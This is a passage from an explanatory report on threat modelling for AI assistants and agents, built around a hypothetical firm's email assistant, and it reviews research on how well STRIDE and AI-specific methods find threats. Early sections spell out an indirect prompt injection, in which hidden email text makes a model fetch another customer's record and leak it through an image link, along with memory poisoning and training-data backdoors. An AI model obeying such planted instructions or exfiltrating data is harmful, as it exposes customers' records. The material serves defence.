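The NCSC also suggests asking what would happen if the model's error rate suddenly rose, and how anyone would notice. A team can ask this without knowing of any particular attack. The NCSC warns that the team can't rely on the model to detect the problem. If the mail sorter began to label complaints as junk, the service desk would just see fewer complaints, and someone would have to check a sample of the junk folder to discover the error.

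### From an incoming email to a leaked record

A list of threats can hide how several small weaknesses combine, so it is worth following at least the worst threat through the diagram step by step. For the indirect prompt injection that leaks a customer's address, the steps are:

1. A stranger emails a complaint with an instruction hidden in it, perhaps in characters that have no width on the screen. The firm wants complaints, so the email crosses the first trust boundary like any other.
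2. The sorter labels it a complaint, which is correct.
3. The assistant's software places the email after the system prompt in the model's input, where nothing enforces a difference between the two.
4. The model follows the hidden instruction and produces a search request for customer 20417.
5. The software confirms that the request is in the right format. The search tool runs it with the assistant's access, which covers every customer.
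6. The software adds the record to the model's input, and the model writes the address into a draft.
7. An employee skims the draft and sends it.

All the software here except the model works as its makers intended. The serious design error is at step 5, where the tool checks what the assistant may see but not who the search is for. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority to do something for a person who lacks that authority.

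An attacker may be able to get data past the employee at step 7, who appears to be the last defence. Van hamme and colleagues identify a way to do this in OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent, which in their example handles support email for a small booking business. The hidden instruction makes the agent write an image link that contains the stolen data. The chat program automatically fetches the image to display it, which sends the data to the attacker's server. If the panel in the appliance firm's mail program loads images in the same way, the attacker receives the address as soon as the employee opens the draft.

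Van hamme and colleagues set out these possibilities in an attack tree. The harm is at the top, in this case customers' records leaving the business. Below it are the objectives an attacker must achieve: manipulating the model and getting the data out. Each objective branches into techniques, and each technique into the routes available in this system. The researchers rate how likely each route is to succeed. An objective takes the rating of its easiest route, because the attacker needs only one. The whole attack takes the rating of its hardest objective, because the attacker must achieve them all. The risk is this likelihood multiplied by the impact.

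With OpenClaw's default settings, the leak scored 9, the maximum. Running the agent's commands in an isolated container without network access left the score at 9, because the attacker could still use email or an image link. The score fell to 3 only with a list of permitted email recipients and a filter for links that contain data. The likelihood of manipulating the model stayed high in all three setups. These scores are the researchers' judgements about a single system, so they are better evidence of which routes exist than of how often attackers would succeed.

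Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring rule can also understate a risk. Suppose an attacker has three independent routes for getting data out, each with a 30% chance of working. The rule counts only the easiest route, so it gives 30%, but the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The researchers therefore recommend looking at the total number of open routes as well as the easiest one.

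### Ranking threats and recording decisions

The appliance firm can't deal with everything at once. The usual way to set an order is to multiply the likelihood of each threat by its impact, here with invented figures for one year:

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injected email leaks customer records | 10% | £50,000 | £5,000 |
| A flood of long emails stalls the assistant | 80% | £5,000 | £4,000 |
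| Poisoned training emails plant a backdoor | 2% | £100,000 | £2,000 |

Now suppose a colleague thinks the chance of a backdoor is 6%. Its expected loss becomes £6,000, and it moves from last place to first. Any figure above 5% would put it first, and nobody at the firm has evidence that could distinguish 2% from 6%. A scale of low, moderate and high would keep the order stable by counting both estimates as low, but that would hide the disagreement.

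Rankings are therefore least reliable for rare and expensive events, often the ones people worry about most. It helps to write down a range instead of a single figure and check whether the decision changes within that range, which it often doesn't. For example, restricting the search tool to the sender's own record takes an afternoon, so the firm should do it whether the leak ranks first or third.

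The same attack can also deserve different ratings in different systems. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a company rates indirect prompt injection as high for a recruitment chatbot and low for one that summarises internal documents. The low rating is fair only if outsiders can't get text into those documents, and many internal documents begin as emails from outside the company.

For each threat, the team can reduce the risk, remove the feature that creates it, transfer the cost through a contract or insurance, or accept the risk. Acceptance is a legitimate choice because ETSI lets system operators weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk. The appliance firm might restrict the search tool, limit the length of emails and accept an occasional slow morning. It might also stop retraining on its own inbox, which would close off the easiest route to a backdoor, but the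 model would slowly fall behind the product range.

The team should record why it made each decision so that others can find out later. Sotiropoulos recommends recording the likelihood, severity and mitigations for each threat, and linking each control to a test. The firm's entry for the leak could record that the service manager and the lead developer estimated the figures in March, that the search tool now returns only the sender's record, that the panel no longer loads images, and that the developer will run 20 hostile emails through the assistant before every release. It should also include the remaining risk that a stranger who can convincingly forge a customer's email address will still receive that customer's record. This is the spoofing threat at the top of the STRIDE table. The firm has accepted this risk for now and named the person who will reconsider it.

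### What AI-specific methods add

Several groups have adapted threat modelling to AI. Their methods keep the diagram and the ranking, and differ mainly in how they help a team think of threats.

STRIDE-AI, which Mauri and Damiani introduced in 2021, starts with the machine learning assets at each stage from data collection to use. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, the method defines how each type of asset can fail and derives threats from the security property that the failure would break. The appliance firm's old emails fail if they no longer reflect what customers and staff really wrote. This failure would break the emails' integrity, which points the team to tampering and so to data poisoning. A team that knows what the emails are for can identify this threat without having heard of data poisoning. The drawback, according to von der Assen and colleagues, is that people have to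 do all of this mapping by hand.

ADMIn (2024), by Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, is simpler. It sorts attacks by whether they target datasets, models or inputs, and gives a fixed list for each, which suits a team with little time. The model list is less relevant to companies that only rent a model from a supplier, as the German company does. The appliance firm fine-tuned its model on its own emails, so it needs at least the lists for datasets and inputs.

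ThreatFinderAI, a tool built by von der Assen and colleagues, automates the search for threats. The user draws the system with a library of 72 symbols for AI assets, such as training data or a pre-trained model. Each symbol has a machine-readable label, which the software looks up in an attack graph, a network that links types of asset to known threats and controls. It draws on three catalogues, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the OWASP AI Exchange and MITRE ATLAS. If the drawing includes training data from an untrusted source, the software can suggest data poisoning. The user still has to discard suggestions that don't apply, and the software can't suggest threats to parts missing from the drawing.

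MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' methods, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE and illustrated with real cases. It divides attacks into tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (the ways of achieving them). Jedrzejewski and colleagues counted 14 tactics and 58 techniques in 2025, six of them specific to language models. No Starch Press lists 15 tactics, so a team should check the current version. In ATLAS's terms, the hidden instruction in the appliance firm's leak gives the attacker initial access and then privilege escalation, and the outgoing draft is exfiltration (the removal of data). Using standard names makes it easier to look up defences and compare notes with other companies, but a team still has to work out which techniques apply to its own system.

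*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) makes that step more systematic with an asset-centric method. The team records what an attacker could do to each AI asset, including abilities the attacker gains through assets from a supplier. A program then compares these abilities with a knowledge base that lists what each attack requires. If the appliance firm trains on its own inbox, for example, every attack that requires control of a few training examples becomes relevant. The method connects the two meanings of "threat model", because an attack's requirements are what a researcher would state as the attacker's knowledge and access. It also makes updating easier, since a new attack needs only a new entry in the knowledge base.

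All these methods are partly memory aids, so a small firm can get some of their benefit at no cost by keeping a list of AI attacks beside its diagram. Experiments are a better guide to how many threats a method finds than its designers' description.

### Agents with tools and memory

Suppose the appliance firm later lets the assistant send routine replies by itself, correct addresses in customer records and keep notes on past conversations. The assistant is then an agent, a system that carries out several steps towards a goal without asking for approval at each one. The old threat model is now wrong in several places.

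The most obvious change is that nobody reads the draft at step 7, so the leak no longer depends on a careless employee. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a scheme from the chip company NVIDIA that treats autonomy itself as a risk and ties safeguards to how independently a system acts. Autonomy also allows serious damage without an attacker. Van hamme and colleagues describe an agent that writes a command to update one customer's booking but omits the condition that identifies it, which could corrupt other customers' bookings. Accidents aren't strictly threats, but they belong in the same document because the same controls often help with both. In Van hamme and colleagues' assessment, giving the agent read-only access to the database cut the risk of this accident from 6 to 3.

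When an assistant has memory, an attack can cause harm days after it arrives. On Monday, a stranger might use an email to get the assistant to save a note that invoices for customers in Leeds should go to a new address. On Friday, the assistant could read that note while answering a genuine customer in Leeds and send the invoice to the wrong place. Examining Friday's email wouldn't reveal the cause, because that email is harmless. In the diagram, memory is a data store with a flow back into the model, and it needs a trust boundary wherever the assistant writes to it. OWASP's guidance for agents, as summarised in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), recommends checking everything that goes into memory, recording where it came from, keeping sessions apart and being able to restore an earlier state.

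Tools create risks in combination. An agent with both a search tool and an email tool can leak the whole database to a stranger, which neither tool could do alone. With two tools there is one pair to consider, and with six there are 15. Sotiropoulos suggests asking what would happen if the system used its connections in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose. As a quick check, he also suggests showing a security specialist the list of connections and permissions and asking what harm someone could do with them.

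For larger systems, in which several agents exchange work, No Starch Press recommends MAESTRO, a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance that OWASP also uses. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers:

- the underlying AI models
- the data that agents retrieve and store
- the software that turns models into agents
- the computers and networks it runs on
- monitoring and evaluation
- security and compliance
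- the wider environment of people, other agents and outside services

A team looks for threats in each layer and then for failures that spread between layers. OWASP researchers applied this method to the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools and data. They found threats at many levels, including manipulated search results, insufficient logs and a rogue server that impersonates a legitimate one.

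Seven layers are probably more than the appliance firm needs for one assistant. The attack tree of Van hamme and colleagues fits better because they designed it around a specific business harm, but they have demonstrated it only on a single agent. *ASTRIDE* (2025) is a lighter option. It adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to agents and uses AI models to suggest threats from a picture of the diagram. The extra category is easy to remember, but it has to cover every new kind of attack on agents, so a team still needs a catalogue to know what to look for.

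### When to revise the threat model

ETSI's standard and the UK government's Code both define threat modelling as something that happens during a system's "design and development phases". This definition is slightly inconsistent with their own rules on regular reviews and changed settings. The rule on changed settings is a requirement with no end date, so the sensible reading is that threat modelling starts in design and continues for as long as the system runs.

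Sotiropoulos interprets "regularly" as anything from continuous or weekly checks for high-risk systems to a quarterly or annual review for low-risk ones. A date in the calendar will catch slow changes and newly published attacks. It will miss a new tool that the firm adds the day after the review, so the team also needs a list of events that trigger a revision:

| Event | Example | What to reconsider |
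|---|---|---|
| New data source | The assistant starts to read product reviews from the web | Trust boundaries, injection and poisoning |
| New tool | It gains the ability to send email | Combinations with every existing tool |
| New model | The replacement can also read images | The supplier, earlier test results and unused functions |
| New configuration | A supervisor widens the search from the sender's record to all records | Every threat that relied on the old setting |
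| Large growth in use | Drafts for each employee rise from 40 to 200 a day | Likelihood, impact and any check by a person |

Sotiropoulos's examples of a changed configuration include switching on a chatbot's feedback form, because it gives attackers a new place to type an attack, and altering the threshold at which a fraud detector raises an alarm.

A team can revise a threat model without starting again. It updates the diagram, applies STRIDE and the list of AI attacks to new or changed elements, and checks whether any earlier decision depended on something that is no longer true. Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose having a language model regenerate the threat model whenever a team adds a component, with people reviewing the result at their next meeting. Their work was at an early stage when they published it, with a trial of ChatGPT on one simple application. The idea is attractive for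 a firm whose coding agent changes the software every day, provided that people do review the results.

Growth in use is the only event in the table that neither ETSI nor the UK government mentions, perhaps because it doesn't change the system itself. But growth can overturn a decision even if the number of attacks stays the same. Suppose the appliance firm based its £50,000 estimate for a leak on 5,000 customers at £10 each. With a 10% chance of a leak each year, the expected loss was £5,000 a year, so the firm rejected a control that would have prevented the leak for £6,000 a year. At 6,000 customers, the expected loss reaches £6,000 a year and the control pays for itself. Growth of a fifth is therefore "large" in this case, and the firm will notice it only if the threat model records the number of customers used in the estimate.

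## How many threats do threat models find?

A team can follow every step of threat modelling and still miss an attack that later succeeds, or list attacks that could never happen. Researchers have measured both errors, mostly by giving students or engineers a description of a system and assessing the threats they report.

### What counts as success

Suppose the appliance firm's assistant faces 20 real threats, and the firm's team lists 12 threats, of which 9 are real. Precision is the share of listed threats that are real, here 9 out of 12, or 75%. Recall is the share of real threats that the team lists, here 9 out of 20, or 45%. A false threat wastes time, and perhaps money on an unnecessary control, while a missed threat leaves a weakness that nobody is watching. A team can raise its recall by listing everything it can think of, so neither figure means much without the other.

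Researchers usually express effort as the number of correct threats found per hour of work. The firm cares most about whether the finished assistant withstands attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which is much harder to measure.

To calculate precision, a researcher only has to judge the threats that a team reported. Calculating recall requires a list of all 20 threats, and nobody has a complete list for a real system. Researchers therefore use a substitute, typically a published catalogue or a list written by experts, but these can include only known attacks. Jedrzejewski and colleagues note that the field has no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model.

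Threat models may not need to find every threat. A report from the Dutch NCSC (2025) describes the aim as software that is "secure enough" for its purpose and for the level of risk its owners will accept. By that standard, a team can miss minor threats if it finds the serious ones. Recall figures, however, usually count trivial and disastrous threats equally.

### Experiments with students

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen made an early attempt to measure STRIDE in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. They taught the method to master's students in computer science, then gave them a four-hour lab and about ten days at home to analyse a system for publishing a digital newspaper. In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams. Two security experts independently marked the 260 reported threats and disagreed on fewer than 4% of them.

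To count what the teams had missed, the experts used the reference book on STRIDE, which divides the six categories into specific attacks. They decided which attacks applied to the newspaper system, and counted an attack as missed if a team gave no example of it.

On average, a team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall 0.36. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour of one person's work, or 0.9 counting the time spent writing them up.

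The number of threats found differed greatly between teams. One team found 53 threats and overlooked 2, while another found 8 and overlooked 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more, but teams that rated the search as harder tended to. Scandariato and colleagues gathered from a questionnaire and conversations with students at the final exam that most had no idea how much they had missed, so a team's feeling that it has finished is poor evidence that it has found all the threats.

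In the third year, another 16 students analysed a version of the system that already had login and access controls. Their precision was 0.76 and their recall 0.31, so the earlier results were not specific to a system without security. Their diagrams were about three times as large, and they found only 0.5 correct threats an hour.

The participants were students, so the results may not apply as well to practitioners. They had received more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who get two hours at most, according to a report that Scandariato and colleagues cite. But they lacked both experience and the inside knowledge that the appliance firm's developers have of their own assistant.

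In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) compared teams that considered each element of the diagram in turn with teams that considered each interaction, such as a sensor sending data to a gateway. The 45 students, nearly all in pairs, analysed a home monitoring system in a two-hour class. Average precision was 0.40 for elements and 0.43 for interactions, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the original experiment, where 110 students worked in larger teams and had more time, the figures were 0.62 and 0.58. Mbaka and Tuma did not count overlooked threats, so they give no figure for recall.

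Strict marking accounts for part of the low precision. The researchers counted a threat as false if the students gave no description or assumption with it, even when they had put it in the right place. One pair submitted 63 false threats, and without that pair the average in its group falls from 11.3 to 6.5.

### Two teams, one truck

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams of professionals at an automotive company who analysed the same system, which updates a truck's control software through a phone app. A team of three used STRIDE, and a team of four used eSTRIDE, a variant in which the team first marks the most valuable assets and then follows only those through the diagram.

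The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. The researchers found that 12 of the STRIDE team's threats were correct and the other 15 were too vague to judge. One entry said "The phone can be hacked" without explaining how. All 13 of the eSTRIDE team's threats were correct. The eSTRIDE team also found eight high-priority threats, compared with the STRIDE team's four.

In 2019 the researchers left the 15 vague entries out when calculating precision, which gave both teams a score of 1. In a longer version of the study with the same title, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues counted the 15 as false, and the STRIDE team's precision fell to 0.4 although its work was the same. Anyone comparing precision across studies should first check how the researchers treated vague answers.

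The longer version adds a second company, where engineers with little security background analysed a system for testing self-driving components. Its two teams found 40 and 32 correct threats, at nearly six an hour, about twice the rate at the first company. But with either method, a smaller share of the threats was high-priority than at the first. The researchers agreed with only 32% of the priorities that the second company's STRIDE team assigned, compared with 73% at the first company. These results suggest that beginners can find many real threats but need help ranking them.

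Tuma and colleagues did not measure recall, but their counts allow a rough estimate. The method is the one biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, where they mark one catch and see what share of the next catch is marked. At the first company, the STRIDE team found 12 threats, including 6 of the eSTRIDE team's 13. If it found the same share of all the threats, the total would be 12 × 13 ÷ 6, or 26, and each team would have found about half of them. At the second company, the teams had 14 threats in common, and the same calculation gives a total of about 91 and a recall of 44% for one team and 35% for the other.

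This estimate assumes that the teams searched independently and that every threat was equally easy to find. Obvious threats that everybody finds make the total look too small, while the deliberately narrow search in eSTRIDE can make it look too large. The results are still not far from the students' 0.36, and a reasonable working guess is that one session finds between a third and a half of the threats experts would recognise.

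The two teams at the truck company together found 19 different correct threats, about 50% more than either found alone. The appliance firm could apply this with little effort by having its service manager and lead developer list threats separately before comparing their lists.

### Diagrams and language models as aids

Preparing the diagram took the truck teams between one and three hours. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such diagrams help people recognise real threats. They asked 98 students in two countries to separate real threats from invented ones in a mixed list. When students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, adding a data flow diagram made no significant difference to their answers.

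An earlier pilot also tested advice from a language model. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, gave 41 students ten real and ten invented threats across two common software tasks. Some students could consult GPT-3.5, some had a data flow diagram, some had both and some had neither. The last column below is calculated from the other two, and a student who guessed would score about 10 in it.

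| Help given | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | Invented threats accepted, out of 10 | Correct decisions, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and GPT-3.5 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students who used the language model, GPT-3.5, accepted more threats, both real and invented. All of them took its first advice. The exact figures matter little, because each group had only about ten students and GPT-3.5 is several generations behind the models of 2026. But people may well accept the first answer from newer models too, and a more fluent model could even encourage the habit.

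Both experiments tested how well people check a list of threats somebody else had written. A diagram could still help a team write the list, for example by reminding them that an insider could change the returns policy. The results are a reason not to insist that every reviewer study the diagram, but they don't show that a team can skip drawing it.

### Can a language model write the threat model?

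A useful test would have a model and a group of experts analyse the same systems separately, then have other experts mark both lists of threats without knowing which came from the model. Most published work does not meet this standard. Jedrzejewski and colleagues proposed their own tool in 2025 and planned to compare it with the tools their industrial partner already used, but their first results came from the small ChatGPT trial.

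In *PriMod4AI*, Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026) automated the search for privacy threats. For each data flow in a diagram, their program retrieves the seven most relevant passages from a library of known privacy threats and prompts a language model to list the threats that apply. They ran it on two AI systems with two open-weight models and reported how much the models agreed.

Agreement between the two models is a weak substitute for accuracy because both received the same retrieved passages and could easily overlook the same threat if the library didn't contain it. Two of the appliance firm's employees would also agree with each other if they worked from the same incomplete checklist.

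The other difficulty is volume. Scandariato and colleagues calculated that a team would list an average of 214 threats if it applied every relevant entry in the STRIDE catalogue to every element of its diagram. The diagrams had an average of 14 elements. A Microsoft prototype tool once generated lists this way and left users to prune them, but its successor at the time of the study did not. If checking one threat takes five minutes, checking 214 takes almost 18 hours, which is longer than the 12 or 13 hours of work an average team spent finding threats unaided.

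Current language models are much better than a fixed catalogue at leaving out threats that plainly don't apply, so they may well reduce this burden. Until someone compares their lists with experts', the appliance firm can sensibly use a model to add to its own list. It should write that list first, because people who see a long, confidently worded draft are likely to stop looking for other threats.

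### Three AI-specific methods on one email system

In 2026, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues published the test closest to the appliance firm's situation. They searched the research literature and narrowed 337 candidate papers down to eight that described suitable methods. They applied three of the methods to the German company's email-processing system. The system has 46 elements, but they looked only at four processes that use generative AI and the data flowing in and out of them.

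Two of the methods, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI, appeared in the last section. The other is a 2024 framework for "AI as a service", which lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets such as data and models. The researchers checked the results against the 2025 edition of the OWASP list:

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
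| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |

The tenth category, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, did not apply to this system. Of the other nine, the methods covered three or four.

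The missing supply-chain threats are the most worrying gap, because the company depends on Microsoft's platform for its workflows and on a rented model for its AI. None of the methods shows a team how to draw a third-party software library or work out what happens if someone tampers with it. The missing threat of excessive agency matters almost as much for a program that acts on strangers' emails. A team could fill both gaps in an afternoon by going through the OWASP list.

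This measure of coverage is generous because a method gets a "yes" for raising a category anywhere relevant, even if it misses most of the ways such an attack could happen. The researchers also did not report how many false threats each method produced, so precision cannot be judged from the table.

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on seven points, including how well each identified important threats and how much effort it would take. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every point, perhaps because it is the only one with software that automates part of the work. All three scored lowest on threats that arise from how people use the system, such as trusting a model's output too readily. One developer said of data leaking through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The team wanted templates, a short training session and a link to the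 software it already uses to assign work.

The developers rated the methods after reading a report on them, without using them, so the ratings are first impressions and the effort scores are guesses. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that they studied only one system, that the methods are hard to compare because they describe threats at different levels of detail, and that matching threats to OWASP categories took some interpretation. They left a category blank when the match was unclear, so the true coverage could be slightly better than the table shows.

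### Attackers in papers and attackers in practice

The AI-as-a-service framework omits prompt injection, although it was published two years after the term appeared. It draws on older academic research and includes attacks such as membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data). These attacks are real, but a fraudster could get a customer's address from the appliance firm much more easily without them.

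*Towards more practical threat models in artificial intelligence security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compares the access researchers assume for the six attacks they study most with what 271 practitioners reported about their own AI systems. Every attack was possible in some of those systems, but researchers often assumed more access than a real attacker would usually have, such as knowledge of the training data or the model.

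A survey like this can show how common the necessary access is, but not how often attacks happen. An attack that is possible in only one company in fifty is still serious for that company. Academic assumptions can also become more realistic as companies change how they use AI. If the appliance firm moved to an open-weight model, an attacker could study the same parameters on their own computer, as many papers assume.

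Jedrzejewski and colleagues judge academic threat models more harshly, calling them unsuitable for industrial purposes. But the academic catalogue was a good source of ideas for the German company's team once someone had removed the entries that assumed access no attacker had. The developers considered prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information the most valuable threats found with the methods, and researchers have studied all three at length. Attacks on the model itself were less useful to the developers because they rent theirs.

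### From a longer list to a safer system

Finding a threat makes a system safer only if the team recognises that it matters, someone fixes it, the fix works, and no later change undoes it. A count of threats found doesn't measure any of this.

Recall also doesn't measure how much each threat could cost. The appliance firm ranked three threats, with expected losses of £5,000 for the leak, £4,000 for the flood of emails and £2,000 for the backdoor. A team that found only the leak could prevent up to 45% of the expected loss, while a team that found only the backdoor could prevent at most 18%, though both would have a recall of one third.

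Scandariato and colleagues offer some direct evidence that threat modelling changes a design. Before applying STRIDE, the four teams in the third year wrote down what the newspaper system needed for logins and access control. Although the researchers had explicitly asked about logins, all four teams neglected them and assumed that a login system existed. After STRIDE, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, encrypted connections, sessions that expire, and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. They also thought of protecting customers from a fake copy of the site.

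That is a considerable improvement, and any security engineer would endorse the requirements. But the study had no comparison group, and the teams had spent an average of 74 hours on the STRIDE exercise in between. They might have written better requirements after spending that much more time with the system using any method. The researchers also compared the requirements only on paper, and requirements don't protect anyone until they are implemented.

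A stronger experiment would have twelve teams build the same email assistant. Six would spend two days on threat modelling, and the other six would spend two extra days on security testing. The same attackers would then try to break into all twelve assistants. The second group needs the extra testing because two days of almost any security work should be better than none.

Practitioners tend to believe that threat modelling works. In their 2024 paper, Mbaka and Tuma cite interviews at four organisations whose staff agreed that threat modelling makes products more secure. Practitioners can see the flaws they found in a session but not the ones they missed, so their view is likely to be too favourable.

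Defenders of threat modelling can reply that counting threats overlooks much of its value, because the discussion is useful even when the team misses many threats. Jedrzejewski and colleagues list communication about risk between security experts, developers and architects among the benefits of threat modelling. At the appliance firm, the service manager might learn that the search tool can open every customer's record, and the developer might learn that employees skim the drafts. Neither fact would appear on a list of threats, but anyone who knows both can see how an address might leak.

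The truck study gives the argument some support. Both teams relied on assumptions about the system to find high-priority threats and to decide which threats they could safely skip. But the STRIDE team agreed on some of its assumptions without writing them down, so a colleague who joined later would not have known about them.

A firm can also check whether the session improved shared understanding by asking the service manager and the developer separately, before and after it, which records the search tool can return and who reads a draft before it goes out. If their answers are closer to each other and to the truth afterwards, the session helped, even if it found few threats. But people can also agree on a list that is missing most of the threats, as several of the student teams did, so shared understanding is a good reason to hold the session but doesn't justify treating the list as complete.

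## Staff awareness and whether training improves it

A threat modelling session can identify a threat only if a participant knows enough to raise it. Official guidance therefore recommends that organisations make their staff aware of attacks on AI. But "awareness" can mean at least four things, and training that produces one may not produce the others.

The appliance firm's lead developer has heard of prompt injection if she knows that attackers can manipulate a language model with text. She understands it if she can explain why the model may follow an instruction in a customer's email, and why labelling the email as data doesn't reliably stop this. She recognises it in her own system if she sees from the search tool's plan that a stranger's email could make the tool open any customer's record. She acts on it if she restricts the tool, even when the launch is due on Friday.

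A quiz can test whether an employee has heard of a threat and understands it. Testing whether she can recognise it in a system requires something like a threat model, and checking whether she acted on it requires the finished system. The students who applied STRIDE to the newspaper system had learned the method but overlooked most of the threats. People can also act without understanding the threat. For example, an employee who always compares the address in a draft with the sender's own will stop some leaks even if she doesn't know what prompt injection is.

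### What each role needs to know

The UK government's Code requires training suited to each person's role. This makes sense because people in different roles make different decisions, and each needs to recognise a threat at the point where they can do something about it. For the appliance firm, that might mean:

| Role | Decision | What to recognise | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Whether to approve the assistant, and by when | An email can contain instructions, so access to customer records is a security decision | Allow time for security work and name someone to own the remaining risk |
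| Data scientist | Which emails to train on | Anyone who writes to the firm can add to the training data | Check where examples came from and keep the previous model |
| Developer | What the search tool can open | The model's output deserves no more trust than the email it has just read | Limit access outside the model |
| Service employee | Whether to send a draft | A draft can contain someone else's address or a promise nobody made | Check it against the sender's details and report anything odd |

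The NCSC adds a group that is easy to miss: people who build with "low code" tools and don't think of themselves as developers. The employee who put together a prototype over a weekend is one of them. The NCSC also warns that data science courses don't always cover security, so a firm can't assume that a well-qualified data scientist has heard of data poisoning.

Threats also differ between ordinary departments. Pfister, Apruzzese and Pekaric (2025), in *Department-Specific Security Awareness Campaigns*, interviewed 16 employees of a multinational company and then surveyed 93 people in human resources and accounting at nine organisations. Human resources staff faced job applications containing malware and messages from people posing as executives. Accountants faced fake invoices, stolen passwords and ransomware. Many found their training too generic, and they preferred short quarterly sessions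 built around realistic scenarios to one long annual session.

These are preferences, and people may prefer a format that teaches them nothing. Pfister and colleagues also searched the literature and found 29 relevant studies, of which only five mentioned tailoring training to a role or department. None examined whether the effect of training varied between departments or types of job. Requiring role-specific training is sensible, but little direct evidence supports it.

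### The AI literacy duty in EU law

Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required providers and deployers (organisations that supply or use AI systems) to support their staff's understanding of AI. EU lawmakers weakened this duty in July 2026. The original wording, given in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025), required these organisations to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and anyone else operating AI on their behalf. The Act gave little indication of what would be sufficient, but the European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* advised that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough.

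The Commission later proposed to remove this duty and instead encourage literacy itself, along with the member states. The European Parliament rejected that idea in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the final text, organisations must still take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they no longer have to guarantee a particular level of it. The European Union explained that the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

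The measures must take account of what staff already know, where they will use the system and whom they will use it on. If the Act covers the appliance firm, the firm must therefore consider its customers when it plans the training. But AI literacy is much broader than security, so a one-hour course on writing good requests and checking the answers could probably satisfy Article 4 without mentioning attackers.

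Dropping the guarantee of a particular result from security training is defensible. The best trials have found that training changes behaviour very little, so an organisation could seldom be sure of delivering the result it promised.

### What practitioners know

Several studies between 2020 and 2023 found that many people who build machine learning systems knew little about attacks on those systems. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises four of them. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. Boenisch and colleagues found low awareness among 72 practitioners, who prioritised making things work. Bieringer and colleagues studied small companies, where some practitioners took the attacks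 seriously while others hadn't heard of them or weren't concerned. People there often confused the attacks with ordinary security problems. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and identified a lack of exposure to the attacks, and to tools for studying them, as a main obstacle.

Most of this research predates the widespread use of language models at work, so it is a poor guide to what people know in 2026. In their own survey of 12 professionals, Kakkad and colleagues found that concern about attacks on machine learning was associated with a background in security, but not with a background in machine learning. If this holds generally, the people who choose training data may be among the least likely to worry about tampering.

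With only 12 people, the result is fragile. The researchers calculated p-values, which give the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed. The p-values were 0.017 and 0.035 for two measures of security background, and 0.101 and 0.056 for the corresponding measures of machine learning background. Because 0.035 and 0.056 are close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, a couple of different answers could have changed the conclusion. The researchers ran six such tests, and a common correction for multiple tests lowers the cut-off to about 0.008, which neither security result meets. Nine of the 12 people had worked in security and ten in machine learning, so at least seven had done both, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two backgrounds.

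Security specialists, at least, now seem to know the main threats by name. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for signs of attack (*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, 2026). The researchers asked about five risks of using language models and deliberately left out prompt injection and data poisoning, but participants kept raising both. The researchers had accepted only people with hands-on experience of language models, so colleagues without it may know less.

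These specialists also worried that they would rely too heavily on the models and miss real attacks, and most rejected using them for core decisions such as detecting an attack. Despite these concerns, they were very willing to adopt the technology, and said competitive pressure left them few alternatives.

Recognising a threat in one's own system seems harder than naming it, as one developer at the German company admitted about the product they had built.

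### What phishing trials have found

There seems to be no large trial of training about attacks on AI. The best evidence on whether security training changes behaviour concerns phishing, emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many organisations send their staff harmless imitations of these emails and count the clicks. Anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the mistake, a method called embedded training.

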